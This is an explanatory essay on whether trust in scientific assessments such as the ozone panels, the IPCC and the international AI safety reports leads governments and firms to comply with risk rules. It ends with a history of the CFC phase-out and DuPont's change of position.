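# Legitimacy of scientific assessments as a basis for compliance with risk rules, from ozone and climate to AI

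## What is a scientific assessment, and how could it lead to compliance?

A scientific assessment is an organised, public effort to gather and judge existing knowledge for decision-makers. Governments commission assessments of dangers that cross borders, such as ozone depletion, climate change and, since 2023, advanced artificial intelligence. They often do so before or during talks on common rules, hoping that a shared account of the facts will make the rules easier to agree on and comply with. Much of the debate over whether this works concerns "legitimacy", a term that scholars of assessments apply to reports and international lawyers apply to rules.

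### What counts as an assessment

*Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, by Clark, Mitchell and Cash, defines an assessment as a formal effort to assemble selected knowledge and make it public in a form useful for decisions. This widely used definition comes from a research programme that compared environmental assessments across many issues and countries. An assessment is formal if outsiders can readily tell who issued it, who took part and what it produced. Some assessments include new research, while others only summarise and evaluate existing knowledge. The decision makers may be company managers, laboratory heads or campaigners as well as officials.

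The word "public" excludes the confidential memo that a science adviser writes for a minister. Clark and colleagues left such advice out because earlier work had led them to suspect that very different factors determine whether private advice has any effect. A journal article is not an assessment either, because it reports one team's own work, mainly to other researchers, and nobody has appointed that team to judge the whole field for decision-makers.

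Advocacy is harder to distinguish from assessment, since some assessments do examine policy options. Its purpose is different, because an advocate aims to win support for a course of action. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, has done both in the same year. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, whose 2026 edition contains no specific policy recommendations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards*. In September 2026 he told the UN Security Council that it faced an unprecedented threat and urged it to act (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*).

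Clark and colleagues began by studying reports but soon concluded that, in almost every case, the influence came from the long process around the report, in which scientists, officials and other interested parties collected data, argued and learned from one another. An official who takes part for two years may change her mind well before the report is published.

Four bodies recur in the discussion of assessments and compliance.

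The ozone panels are the oldest of these bodies. Governments agreed to create them in 1988, a year after signing the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits ozone-depleting chemicals. The UN Environment Programme's *Assessment Panel Overview* lists three panels today (on the science, on environmental effects, and on technology and economics), which consolidate their key findings every four years.

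The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate science for its member governments, which commission and approve its work. According to *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993), the UN Environment Programme and the World Meteorological Organization convened the panel, which had been working for two years when formal climate negotiations opened in February 1991.

The UK government commissioned the International AI Safety Report (the AI Safety Report) after hosting a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. Its secretariat is in the UK's AI Security Institute, according to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks recommends solutions*. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that these experts had full discretion over the content.

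The newest body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel). The UN General Assembly appointed its 40 members, and Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes the purpose as giving member states a shared evidence base.

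### From a report to reduced harm

For an assessment to reduce harm through rules, people with power must first hear the findings and change their beliefs. Their government must then accept an obligation, by treaty, law or public commitment, and comply with it, meaning that its behaviour matches the obligation. Finally, that behaviour must reduce the harm.

"Influence" is a looser term than any of these. Clark and colleagues at first looked for it only in changes to policy and behaviour, but found that this missed much of what assessments do. They widened the definition to include any change that an assessment causes in an "issue domain", the arena in which people with different beliefs and interests contend over a common problem. A new participant, a shift in goals, a new institution or a different agenda all count. This definition is fair to assessments that work slowly, but it also means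 that an assessment can count as influential even if no government has accepted a costly obligation or complied with one.

The chain can break at every link, and there are real cases of each.

Some reports never change the beliefs of the people they are meant for. In the volume that Clark and colleagues introduce, Frank Biermann describes how global reports on climate and biodiversity had far less influence in India than in the developed world. The reports were the same everywhere, but the audience's relationship with the people who made them differed.

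Belief may also fail to produce an obligation. In the same volume, Susanne Moser studied coastal management in Maine and Hawai'i, where projections of sea-level rise had little direct effect on policy. But the projections contributed, to varying degrees, to slower changes in how each state managed its coast, an example of influence without acceptance.

Governments accepted limits on their warships in the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s and then broke them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) report in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* that the treaty allowed battle cruisers to be converted into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* came out closer to 36,000. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by a fifth. The treaty had no expert panel behind it, so it illustrates only the link between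 accepting an obligation and complying with it.

Finally, countries can comply with a rule without solving the problem it was meant to address. Chayes and Chayes note that the parties to the international whaling convention complied fully with the quotas its commission set. The whale population still crashed because the quotas were too high.

High compliance can also mislead because a government may meet an obligation by doing what it would have done anyway. Downs and colleagues point out that most of the cuts in ozone-depleting emissions came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol, and they cite economists who concluded that the treaty largely formalized reductions that polluters were already prepared to make. They define a treaty's "depth" as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Perfect compliance with a shallow treaty is weak evidence that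 a trusted report, or anything else, changed what states did.

The links also overlap in practice. Chayes and Chayes describe treaty-making as a process in which governments "explore, redefine, and sometimes discover their interests", often over years of preparatory meetings. If that is right, an assessment used in those meetings may affect compliance long before a rule exists, by helping governments shape an obligation they can accept. But it may equally help them settle on one that requires little of them.

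### Legitimate reports and legitimate rules

According to Clark and colleagues, users regard an assessment as legitimate when they believe its process was fair and took account of the concerns and insights of the people with a stake in it. They distinguish legitimacy from salience (the assessment bears on a decision the user faces) and credibility (its facts and methods are sound). They treat a sufficient level of all three as necessary for influence, but not as a guarantee of it. Earlier, *Information as Influence* (Clark, Mitchell and colleagues, 2002) had made the stronger claim that an audience's judgements of these three qualities determine whether it will change its thoughts, decisions and behaviour.

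In *Fairness in International Law and Institutions*, the international lawyer Thomas Franck defines a rule's legitimacy as the quality that leads people to think the rule is fair because those who made and applied it followed "right process". He argues that legitimate rules promote voluntary compliance, and he names four signs of legitimacy: determinacy, symbolic validation, coherence and adherence.

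A good scientific report may do little for a rule that lacks determinacy, or clarity in its text. A 1958 convention let coastal states claim the continental shelf to a depth of 200 metres, or beyond that to wherever they could exploit its resources, so the boundary moved as drilling technology advanced. Even a flawless survey of the seabed, fair to every country, would have left this rule just as vague. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea replaced it with limits based on measured distances and depths.

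A legitimate rule gives a government a kind of reason to act that Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, call "content-independent". Their example is a club member who follows the club's rules because he agreed to them, whatever he thinks of any particular rule. A legitimate scientific report gives its reader a reason to believe its findings, but trusting the experts who wrote it gives a government no similar reason to act. A government can regard the IPCC as fair, accept all its findings, and still hold that a climate treaty assigns it too large a share of the cuts.

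Buchanan and Keohane distinguish two senses of legitimacy and fault Franck's earlier work for blurring them. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it does. The distinction also applies to expert panels, since how much people trust a panel may not match how much trust it has earned. Hurd, in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*, uses only the sociological sense, defining legitimacy as an actor's belief that a rule or institution ought to be obeyed. This definition leaves open whether the rule is just.

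Hurd's choice is the right one for explaining behaviour, since officials act on what they believe about a panel or a treaty. But it could make the argument circular. If a researcher infers from a state's obedience that the state finds a rule legitimate, "legitimacy produces compliance" becomes true by definition. Researchers therefore need evidence of the belief other than obedience, and Hurd concedes that nobody can observe an actor's beliefs directly.

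### Why states comply at all

Franck's *Legitimacy in the International System* (1988) opens with surprise that nations ever obey international law, given how little coercion stands behind it. Three explanations dominate the literature:

- **Enforcement.** States comply when punishment would cost them more than cheating would gain, so deeper agreements need heavier penalties (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom).
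- **Capacity and management.** States generally mean to comply, and when they fail the usual causes are unclear treaties, limited capacity and changing circumstances, which assistance, openness and dispute settlement can remedy (Chayes and Chayes).
- **Legitimacy.** States feel a pull towards rules that they believe came from the right process, even without a penalty (Franck).

The first two disagree most sharply. Downs and colleagues accept that compliance with treaties is high and enforcement is rare, but they deny that high compliance shows enforcement is unnecessary. They compare this to a school orchestra that stops rehearsing but makes no more mistakes because it has switched to easier pieces. States similarly choose which treaties to sign, and they avoid those that would need penalties they are unwilling to impose. The paper models two countries that start with tariffs of 100 per cent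 and agree to cut them. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

Chayes and Chayes make a more modest claim than their critics sometimes allow. They call the propensity to comply a background assumption and say that nobody can verify the general level of compliance empirically. They defend the assumption on the grounds that recalculating every commitment takes a lot of resources, bureaucracies follow rules by habit, states negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and officials feel bound by law. This argument fits routine obligations well but the naval treaty badly. Downs and colleagues grant that the treaty was vague about what counted as a naval base, but its tonnage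 limit was clear.

The explanations for compliance overlap. In a review of the field, Simmons notes that scholars who stress shared norms hardly rule out coercion. A single government may fear a penalty, lack inspectors and respect the rule at the same time.

### A worked illustration

A simple condition helps to show where a trusted report could enter such a decision. It is an illustration made for this text, with invented numbers, and none of the authors above proposed it. Suppose that a government complies if

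p × D × s + R ≥ C

where p is the probability of harm as the government believes it to be, D is the damage if the harm occurs, s is the share of that damage that the government's own compliance averts, R is the reputational, legal or felt pressure to comply, and C is the cost of complying. D, R and C are in the same units.

Let D be 100, s be 0.05, R be zero and C be 6. A government that puts the probability of harm at 0.2 expects its compliance to avert 0.2 × 100 × 0.05 = 1 unit of damage. An alarming report then leads it to raise that estimate to 0.8. The expected benefit rises to 4, still below the cost of 6. Even if the government were certain of harm, the benefit would be only 5. With the probability at 0.8, the government complies if the cost falls to 3. The lower cost alone would not have been enough, because the benefit at the original probability was 1.

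The obstacle is that s is small. Each government pays the whole cost of its own compliance but averts only a twentieth of the damage, so it does better to let the others act. If a government's compliance averted 30 per cent of the damage, its expected benefit would reach 6 at the original probability, even if it had read no report.

Trust in the panel affects compliance in only some of these cases. Suppose the government suspects the panel of bias and moves its belief only halfway, from 0.2 to 0.5. The benefit is then 2.5. If the cost is 3, the government does not comply, though it would have if it had fully believed the panel. If the cost is 6, it would not comply even with full belief, so making the panel fairer would improve the panel's standing without changing the outcome.

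Chayes and Chayes would object that governments seldom repeat such calculations once a rule is in place. The condition therefore applies better to the first decision to comply, or to a later one made under strain, than to routine behaviour.

Of the five terms, a trusted report most easily changes p and D, the beliefs about how likely and how bad the harm is. It can sometimes correct a government's belief about s, such as by showing how much of the damage comes from its own territory. It can also lower the cost that a government expects, if the experts have studied substitutes and prices. UNEP's description of the ozone panels includes technological and financial information for this kind of decision. The actual cost falls only when someone invents a cheaper method or pays part of the bill, as with the help that Chayes and Chayes recommend.

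R is the term a panel can influence least. It rises with penalties, which Downs and colleagues would favor, and with the sense of duty that Franck attributes to legitimate rules, but both depend on the rule and the institutions behind it. A report raises R indirectly, when other governments, courts or campaigners cite its findings against a state that has already promised to act.

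## What makes an assessment salient, credible and legitimate?

The claim that users must find an assessment salient, credible and legitimate comes from the Global Environmental Assessment Project, a team of scholars centred on Harvard University. The three qualities can be hard to distinguish in real cases.

### How the project arrived at three attributions

Clark and colleagues recount that they first expected the content of reports, and the links between the people who wrote them and the people who used them, to explain most of the differences in influence. Credibility interested them most, because policymakers cannot check claims about atmospheric chemistry themselves and have to decide whom to believe. They asked whether assessments did better when scientists worked closely with treaty negotiators or at a distance from them, and how organisers chose between the best scientists and less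 expert people whom the users already trusted.

Existing theories disagreed about how governments respond to information. In the "rational actor" model of policymaking, officials welcome any information that helps them reach their goals, so a good report should be enough to influence them. In other models, officials have little time, rely on rules of thumb and settle for a decision that is good enough. Many scholars of international relations were more doubtful still, and thought that governments regard information from abroad as an attempt to manipulate them. If so, a weak country would see an international assessment as another tool of strong countries.

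When the team reviewed its first cases midway through the project, it shifted its attention from the reports to the process around them and began to consider salience and legitimacy as well as credibility. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that earlier scholars had raised each of these points, though nobody had combined them in quite this way.

Readers can often tell from the text alone whether a report addresses their problem, but to judge whether the process was fair, they have to know who took part, who chose the participants and whose objections they heard.

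### The definitions, and some cases that strain them

*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) gives the fullest definitions of the three terms, developing them from an imagined case. When one scientist advises one official, the scientist may answer a question the official is not asking, which is a problem of salience. If a second scientist disagrees with the first, the official must decide which is more credible. If a second official with different interests joins, the two officials may disagree about whose concerns the experts should study and how to choose the experts. This is a problem of legitimacy, and it helps to explain why legitimacy matters so much when many governments share one report.

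Salience depends on subject, timing and scale. A farmer, for example, needs to know when the rain will come as well as how much will fall. The Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s lacked salience for its intended audience, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity. They had little interest in the questions it addressed and largely ignored it.

Credibility covers technical adequacy as well as scientific plausibility. Most users can test neither, so they judge credibility "by proxy", looking at who took part, which organisations backed the work and whether those organisations have been right before.

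An assessment is legitimate only if its users see the process as fair and unbiased and believe that the experts considered the values and circumstances of different parties.

A report written without input from the countries it concerns can be salient and credible but still lack legitimacy. The IPCC had something of this problem in its early years. Its founders gave priority to credibility, through peer review and careful vetting of participants, and people from developing countries began to question the lack of scientists and perspectives from their regions. People can raise this kind of objection without disputing any of a report's figures. Suppose that a report on flooding measures damage by the value of the property lost. A country where floods drive a million people from cheap houses could look less harmed than one where they ruin a few thousand expensive ones. An official from the first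 country might find the report accurate and relevant and still refuse to rely on it, because nobody from her country had a chance to propose another measure.

An inclusive report can fail by being too vague to use. A panel with members from every region might hold months of hearings and agree unanimously that a class of chemicals "may pose significant risks in some circumstances". Every government has been heard and no chemist would dispute the statement, but it doesn't help a regulator who must set a permitted concentration by the end of the year. The panel's inclusiveness may even have caused the vagueness, if its members could not all agree on anything more specific.

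Some disputes involve both legitimacy and credibility. Before the cod stocks off Newfoundland and Labrador collapsed, official stock assessments used catch data from the offshore fleet but had no comparable way to include the falling catches that inshore fishermen reported. Cash and colleagues treat the inshore fishermen's complaint as mainly about legitimacy, since the process took account of only one side. But the falling catches were also evidence about the size of the stock, so the unfair process probably made the science worse.

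### Whose judgement, and how much is enough

Both groups of researchers call the three qualities "attributions", because users attribute them to an assessment and different users may disagree. Cash and colleagues illustrate this with the High Plains Aquifer, which supplies farms across the central United States. A state official may trust a study because the state's geological survey employs the best geologists in the state and had its work peer-reviewed. A landowner may dismiss the same study because the geologists do not know the conditions on his land. Calling a report "legitimate" is therefore incomplete without saying to whom, since the same climate reports can be influential in rich countries and much less so in India.

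People are more inclined to find information salient, credible or legitimate when others already do. An early endorsement or walkout by a respected government could therefore sway others who have never examined the process.

Salience, credibility and legitimacy each have their own threshold, and an assessment can fail if its users judge it to fall short on any one of them, whatever its other strengths. Clark and colleagues note that people also ignore new information when they are firmly committed to their existing goals or believe that others respond only to power.

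Cash and colleagues say there are thresholds for salience, credibility and legitimacy but don't specify them. They expect the thresholds to vary between issues and over time within one issue. The US National Assessment of Climate Change, for instance, first gathered regional groups to help set its agenda, which helped make it salient and legitimate. It then moved to more selective expert analysis, which helped make it credible.

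This flexibility is realistic, but it makes the claim hard to refute. When an assessment fails, an analyst can always say that it must have fallen short of some threshold. To avoid this circular reasoning, researchers would have to measure users' judgements before knowing the outcome. An assessment that clearly changed the decisions of people who thought it unfair would then count against the theory.

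### Design choices and their side effects

In *Information as Influence*, Clark and colleagues argue that institutions reach the thresholds for salience, credibility and legitimacy through rules about participation, framing, and scope and content. Organisers at least partly control these rules, but a change meant to raise one attribution often lowers another.

The most obvious choice organisers face is who participates. Bringing in scientists from countries that had been left out can lead readers to see an assessment as more salient, credible and legitimate, because the newcomers add knowledge the others lacked, ask questions that matter at home, and give their governments some sense of ownership of the result. But it can also backfire. One government may insist on a participant whom another considers unacceptable, and if seats seem to be allocated by country rather than expertise, readers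 may suspect that politics has biased the science.

The choice of questions has similar effects. Officials who help to write the questions are more likely to find the answers useful. If organisers widen the questions to cover everyone's concerns, they gain legitimacy but may lose users with a narrower need. A study of sea-level rise that also covers migration, fisheries and compensation will be relevant to more governments but may help a harbour engineer less.

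Peer review protects credibility but takes time. Sarkki, Niemelä and colleagues (2014) examined such conflicts in *Balancing credibility, relevance and legitimacy*, including those between speed and quality and between clarity and complexity. An assessment that spends an extra year in review may reach negotiators after they have settled the text. A summary short enough for a minister to read will omit qualifications that the scientists consider essential.

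The last choice is how far to separate scientists from officials. Isolation guards against political pressure but keeps officials from explaining what they need to know. It caused a similar problem at the International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center, where breeders in conventional programmes kept farmers out of the research because they feared that involving them would make field trials impossible to standardise. The breeders' work stayed credible to other scientists, but Cash and colleagues report that the resulting crops lacked the taste and storage qualities farmers wanted, and that farmers did not see the process as legitimate because nobody had consulted them. The centre has since experimented with dividing the stages of breeding between farmers and scientists.

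Very close ties between an assessment body and a government can make the body look politicised. Canada's scientific advisory committee on Atlantic fisheries was embedded in the government's fisheries department, and inshore fishermen who thought the department was politicised thought the same of the committee. The department later opened its assessments to more people. Preliminary interviews suggested that both legitimacy and credibility improved, so a reform does not always have to sacrifice one for the other.

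Cash and colleagues recommend boundary organisations, which work between scientists and decision makers and answer to both. Their most detailed example is a computer model of the aquifer in south-west Nebraska. Farmers and state water managers choose the questions, such as what would happen to the water level if the state capped pumping or if farmers switched from corn to wheat. Scientists at the US Geological Survey do the modelling and submit it for peer review, while local technicians supply measurements from wells. The manager of the local water district and a county adviser from the state university mediate between the scientists and the model's users. Both mediators answer to locally elected boards as well as to the state or the university.

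In this arrangement, questions and data cross the boundary but control over scientific methods does not. It suits Nebraska, where everyone involved lives under the same state laws. Governments negotiating a treaty have no common electorate or superior authority, so an international panel has to find another way of answering to both sides. Cash and colleagues say they have found no formula for balancing salience, credibility and legitimacy.

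### A scored example

Invented numbers make the threshold claim more precise. Suppose that three governments each score the same report on a toxic chemical from 0 to 10, and that each attribution must reach at least 5. The report can then influence a government only if

min(salience, credibility, legitimacy) ≥ 5

where "min" means the lowest of the three scores.

| Government | Salience | Credibility | Legitimacy | Average | Lowest score | Can the report influence it? |
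|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 9 | 7 | 8.0 | 7 | Yes |
| B | 9 | 9 | 3 | 7.0 | 3 | No |
| C | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5.3 | 5 | Yes |

Government B considers the report highly relevant and scientifically excellent, but it took no part in the work and thinks the process was unfair. B's scores average 7.0 and C's average 5.3, but the report can influence C and not B, because excellent science cannot make up for B's failing score on legitimacy.

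Suppose the organisers now add scientists from B and a chapter on what substitutes would cost poorer countries. B's legitimacy score rises from 3 to 6, and B passes. But the extra work delays publication by a year, and C had to decide before then, so C's salience score drops from 6 to 4. A suspects some political bargaining and lowers its credibility score from 9 to 7, which is still above the threshold, so the report can still influence A. The report can therefore still influence two of the three governments, but they are now A and B instead of A and C.

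The example assumes that the strict threshold holds. A government desperate for information might tolerate a process it considers unfair. A high score would then partly make up for a low one, and an average would predict the government's behaviour better than the threshold would.

### What the cases could show

Clark and colleagues say they chose their cases to develop propositions, not to test them. They had little earlier comparative work to build on, so they wanted cases that would broaden knowledge and prepare for later tests. Most of the cases about links between global and local decisions did not meet their own definition of a global environmental assessment. They included these cases because close regional comparisons could suggest how institutions carry information from one level to another.

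Drawing a framework from a set of cases is a sensible way to begin a field, but the framework will naturally fit those cases. The authors distinguish conclusions that most of their cases support, such as the claim that influence varies between audiences, from those that rest on one or two. The idea that an assessment's influence depends on how much rival information it faces is one of the more speculative conclusions.

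Political change outside an assessment may also account for much of its influence. In the same volume, Stacy VanDeveer links the growing influence of acid rain assessments in Central and Eastern Europe largely to the region's changing politics rather than to changes in the assessments.

The choice of outcome matters even more for compliance, because the project measured influence. In his chapter, Anthony Patt examines why some farmers in Zimbabwe used forecasts based on El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, to decide what to plant and others did not. A farmer who acts on a forecast hopes for a better harvest, but a government that complies with an emissions limit has no such private reward. The three attributions could therefore fully explain the farmer's choice and still explain little about the government's.

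### Later criticism and revision

Researchers later used the three attributions as a checklist for judging institutions that link science and policy. In *Conceptualizing credibility, relevance and legitimacy for evaluating the effectiveness of science–policy interfaces*, Heink, Marquard and colleagues (2015) object that the concepts are vague and have various meanings.

The original definitions of credibility and legitimacy overlap. Cash and colleagues make freedom from bias part of legitimacy, but they also say that users doubt the credibility of results they believe were determined by "interests" and not science. A suspicion of bias therefore lowers both ratings. A survey that asked officials to rate credibility and legitimacy separately might measure the same feeling of trust twice, and so could not show which of the two had made the difference. Cash and colleagues acknowledge that the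 attributions are not mutually exclusive.

*Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)* draws on more than seventy interviews with policymakers about urban water and concludes that the three attributions reflect mainly the perspective of scientists. It proposes applicability, comprehensiveness, timing and accessibility instead. Applicability and timing already fall under salience as Cash and colleagues define it, so the more striking change is the omission of fairness. This may be because city water managers seldom have to agree on the facts with a rival government. Treaty negotiators regularly do, so the finding may not apply to them.

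Sarkki, Tinch and colleagues (2015), in *Adding 'iterativity' to the credibility, relevance, legitimacy*, keep the three attributions and add a fourth, iterativity, to capture how relations between science and policy change over time. This corrects a weakness of any single set of scores, which misses such changes. For example, a government that distrusts a panel's first report may help write its third.

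The political scientist Peter Haas puts more weight on legitimacy than the original project did. In *The Epistemic Authority of Solution-Oriented Global Environmental Assessments* (2017), he argues that assessments that examine solutions depend on legitimacy for their effectiveness and influence. There is good reason to expect this, because experts who compare policies also have to compare who would pay for them, and accurate measurement cannot settle who ought to pay.

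In a later paper, *Preserving the Epistemic Authority of Science in World Politics* (2018), Haas asks why states defer to experts at all, now that expertise is increasingly contested. Deferring means accepting a finding because of who made it, without checking it oneself. The three attributions of salience, credibility and legitimacy describe how an assessment wins deference only from an audience that is willing to defer to somebody.

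Haas (2018) suggests why some audiences reject scientific assessments. He describes attacks on organised science in the United States, Britain and the United Nations by climate denialists and other groups who fear the regulation that would follow from relying on scientists. If he is right about their motives, they find fault with a panel partly because they expect the rule its findings support to cost them money, so a fairer process would not win them over. Haas proposes defending science in public debate with broader arguments for its usefulness and legitimacy.

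Haas is not pessimistic about assessments in general. *A road map for global environmental assessments* (Kowarsch, Jabbour and colleagues, 2017), which he co-authored, argues that well-designed global assessments have more potential for legitimacy and government support than other ways of linking science, policy and society. This claim is comparative and leaves open how much support a given assessment will receive.

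*Salience, Credibility and Legitimacy in a Rapidly Shifting World of Knowledge* (Cash and Belloy, 2020) revisits the framework, which Cash helped develop, in light of four pressures: the need to link local and global decisions, demands for equity, digital technology, and a "post-truth" politics in which evidence counts for less. It concludes, from what it calls tentative explorations, that the framework remains useful. It also offers hypotheses for others to test, including that institutions that deliberately link local and global work will produce more trusted knowledge and more action.

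The referees' comments on Cash and Belloy's draft, which the journal published, are sharper than the article's abstract. One referee warned that readers could take the paper for an "uncritical reconfirmation" of the framework, and Cash and Belloy responded by acknowledging some of the critiques. Another doubted that more formal standards of credibility would help when whole communities can disregard the data. That referee also pointed out that complex data analysis can shut people out of a decision if they cannot see the assumptions behind the analysis.

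The first of these referees also noted that the draft said little about institutional barriers to using knowledge, including decisions made above the level where experts and users meet. For example, a fisheries official may help shape a stock assessment, trust its methods and find it relevant to her work, but still lack the authority to close the fishery.

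## Did the ozone assessments bring governments and chemical companies to comply?

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the world eliminated about 95 per cent of its use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once used in refrigerators and aerosol sprays. *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* (Gareau, 2010) quotes Kofi Annan, the former UN Secretary-General, calling the treaty "perhaps the single most successful international agreement to date". Governments signed it before scientists had shown that CFCs were thinning the ozone layer, and its expert panels began work only after the signing. This order of events does not fit well with many observers' view of ozone protection as a model of how science should inform a treaty.

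### From a hypothesis to a treaty

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed that CFCs could destroy stratospheric ozone, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. CFCs are so stable that they reach the stratosphere intact. Ultraviolet light then breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which converts ozone into ordinary oxygen. Because the reaction doesn't use up the chlorine, a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. The British scientist James Lovelock had already found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the atmosphere, but nobody had measured any loss of ozone.

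American officials and companies acted on the hypothesis anyway. A federal task force concluded in 1975 that CFC emissions were "a legitimate cause for concern", according to Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer*. That year Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other companies followed. By 1978 the United States had banned CFCs in aerosols, except for medical uses such as inhalers. The sociologist Reiner Grundmann points out in *The role of expertise in governance processes* that the law required only "a reasonable expectation" of harm, not conclusive proof. The ban was also cheap, because companies could switch to roll-on deodorants, pumps and butane sprays. It covered about half of American CFC use. Several European countries adopted similar limits, but Britain, France and Italy resisted.

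After the US National Academy of Sciences predicted an ozone loss of 16 per cent, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed in 1980 to extend the restrictions beyond aerosols and eventually ban CFCs altogether. In 1982 and 1983 the Academy lowered its estimate to between 2 and 4 per cent. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, report that pressure for wider controls then faded, partly because the Reagan administration disliked regulation.

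Studies of the available technology did not help regulators either. In 1979 the Rand Corporation, a research institute, concluded that the United States could cut its CFC use by at most 25 per cent at any price, and a committee of the Academy put the limit at 50 per cent. Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, writes in *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* (2002) that both studies reinforced the industry's claim that cuts would be difficult and costly. Supporters of deeper cuts lacked the technical knowledge to rebut it.

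In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and monitoring but set no binding limits on CFCs. At about the same time, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) began their joint assessments with *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*. According to UNEP's *Synthesis of the Reports* (1999), a review by the treaty's expert panels, scientists could not yet distinguish any loss caused by CFCs from natural variation. They did predict substantial losses in the coming decades if emissions kept growing, and expected the ozone layer to take decades or even centuries to recover.

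Also in 1985, British scientists reported a severe springtime loss of ozone over Antarctica. No model had predicted this "ozone hole", and scientists disagreed about whether industrial chlorine or natural conditions had caused it.

The ozone hole was still unexplained in September 1987, when 24 countries and the European Economic Community concluded the Montreal Protocol. They agreed to freeze CFC production and consumption at 1986 levels and then halve them in stages by the end of the 1990s. They also agreed to freeze production of halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Officially, the delegates did not consider the hole, though Grundmann believes it influenced them anyway. Governments were acting on a forecast, as a precaution. Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators, later told the US Senate that the treaty addressed dangers that rested "on scientific theories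 rather than on proven facts" (Benedick, 2005).

Evidence of actual damage arrived within months. In late 1987 instruments on research aircraft detected chlorine monoxide over Antarctica, which strongly implicated chlorine compounds in the ozone hole. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported that ozone had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent over the northern hemisphere, and by up to 6 per cent in winter. Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, stresses that the panel's members agreed on the global decline but not on the causes. Even so, 80 countries endorsed a full phase-out of CFCs in May 1989, and in June 1990 the parties to the Protocol agreed in London to complete it by 2000. The decision to end production therefore followed a joint assessment of measured losses, unlike the earlier decision to halve it.

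### DuPont's promise

DuPont was the world's largest producer of CFCs, which it sold under the name Freon. On 30 June 1975 it took out a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times*, promising to stop production if "reputable evidence" showed that its products endangered health by depleting ozone. DuPont had publicly tied its conduct to scientific evidence, but it could still decide which evidence was reputable.

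For the next ten years DuPont argued that no such evidence existed. It joined other producers in spending $3 million to $5 million on academic research, and it asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results. It also warned that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. Its chemists had identified several substitutes by the late 1970s, but all were too toxic or too expensive to compete. When the Academy lowered its estimates and regulation became less likely, the company stopped funding the search for substitutes.

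DuPont changed its position on CFC production in 1986. That June, two of its scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began to calculate what rising production would do to the ozone layer, using models and assumptions similar to those of the 1985 international assessment. They found significant ozone losses in almost every scenario, and senior managers accepted their conclusion that production should not grow further. This is the clearest case of an assessment, or at least its methods, influencing a company's decision before the treaty.

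In September 1986 DuPont announced its support for a protocol to limit emissions worldwide. The company still denied that current emissions posed any immediate hazard, and it cited 20 years of measurements that showed no persistent change in global ozone. It had previously treated gaps in the science as a reason to wait, but it now reasoned that, because scientists could not specify a safe rate of growth, it would be prudent to limit emissions while they continued their research. By its own account, DuPont had still not seen the evidence of harm it had asked for in 1975, so evidence alone cannot explain the change.

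The prospect of regulation partly explains the industry's response. EPA officials said publicly that only an immediate cut of 85 per cent would stop chlorine from accumulating in the atmosphere. Steed and the director of the industry's lobbying alliance believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. DuPont also had reason to prefer a treaty to a national law, because a treaty would bind its European competitors too. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that American producers had lost about a fifth of the world market because of the aerosol ban, while European companies went on selling CFCs for sprays.

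Substitutes made the treaty even more attractive to DuPont. The company made little profit on the most common CFCs because it had to give large customers heavy discounts. It expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few rivals had the skill and capital to make them. Customers could afford the increase because the refrigerant was a small part of the price of a refrigerator. But few would pay more while cheap CFCs were still on sale, so DuPont needed governments to create a market for the substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe relied partly on help from DuPont officials, who may have remembered their motives selectively. But the market structure supports Maxwell and Briscoe's account, since large producers could bear the cost of the transition more easily than small ones. By 1989 the three smallest American producers all had new owners.

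In early 1988, three US senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused on 4 March. *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace paper, quotes his letter, in which he reaffirmed the promise of 1975 but wrote that the evidence did not yet call for dramatic cuts. The Ozone Trends Panel published its findings later that month. McFarland had been its only member from industry, and he and Steed immediately advised the head of the Freon division that DuPont should end nearly all CFC production. Senior managers accepted the advice within a week and announced a complete phase-out, three weeks after Heckert's refusal according to the chronology in *Additional Dates of Interest*.

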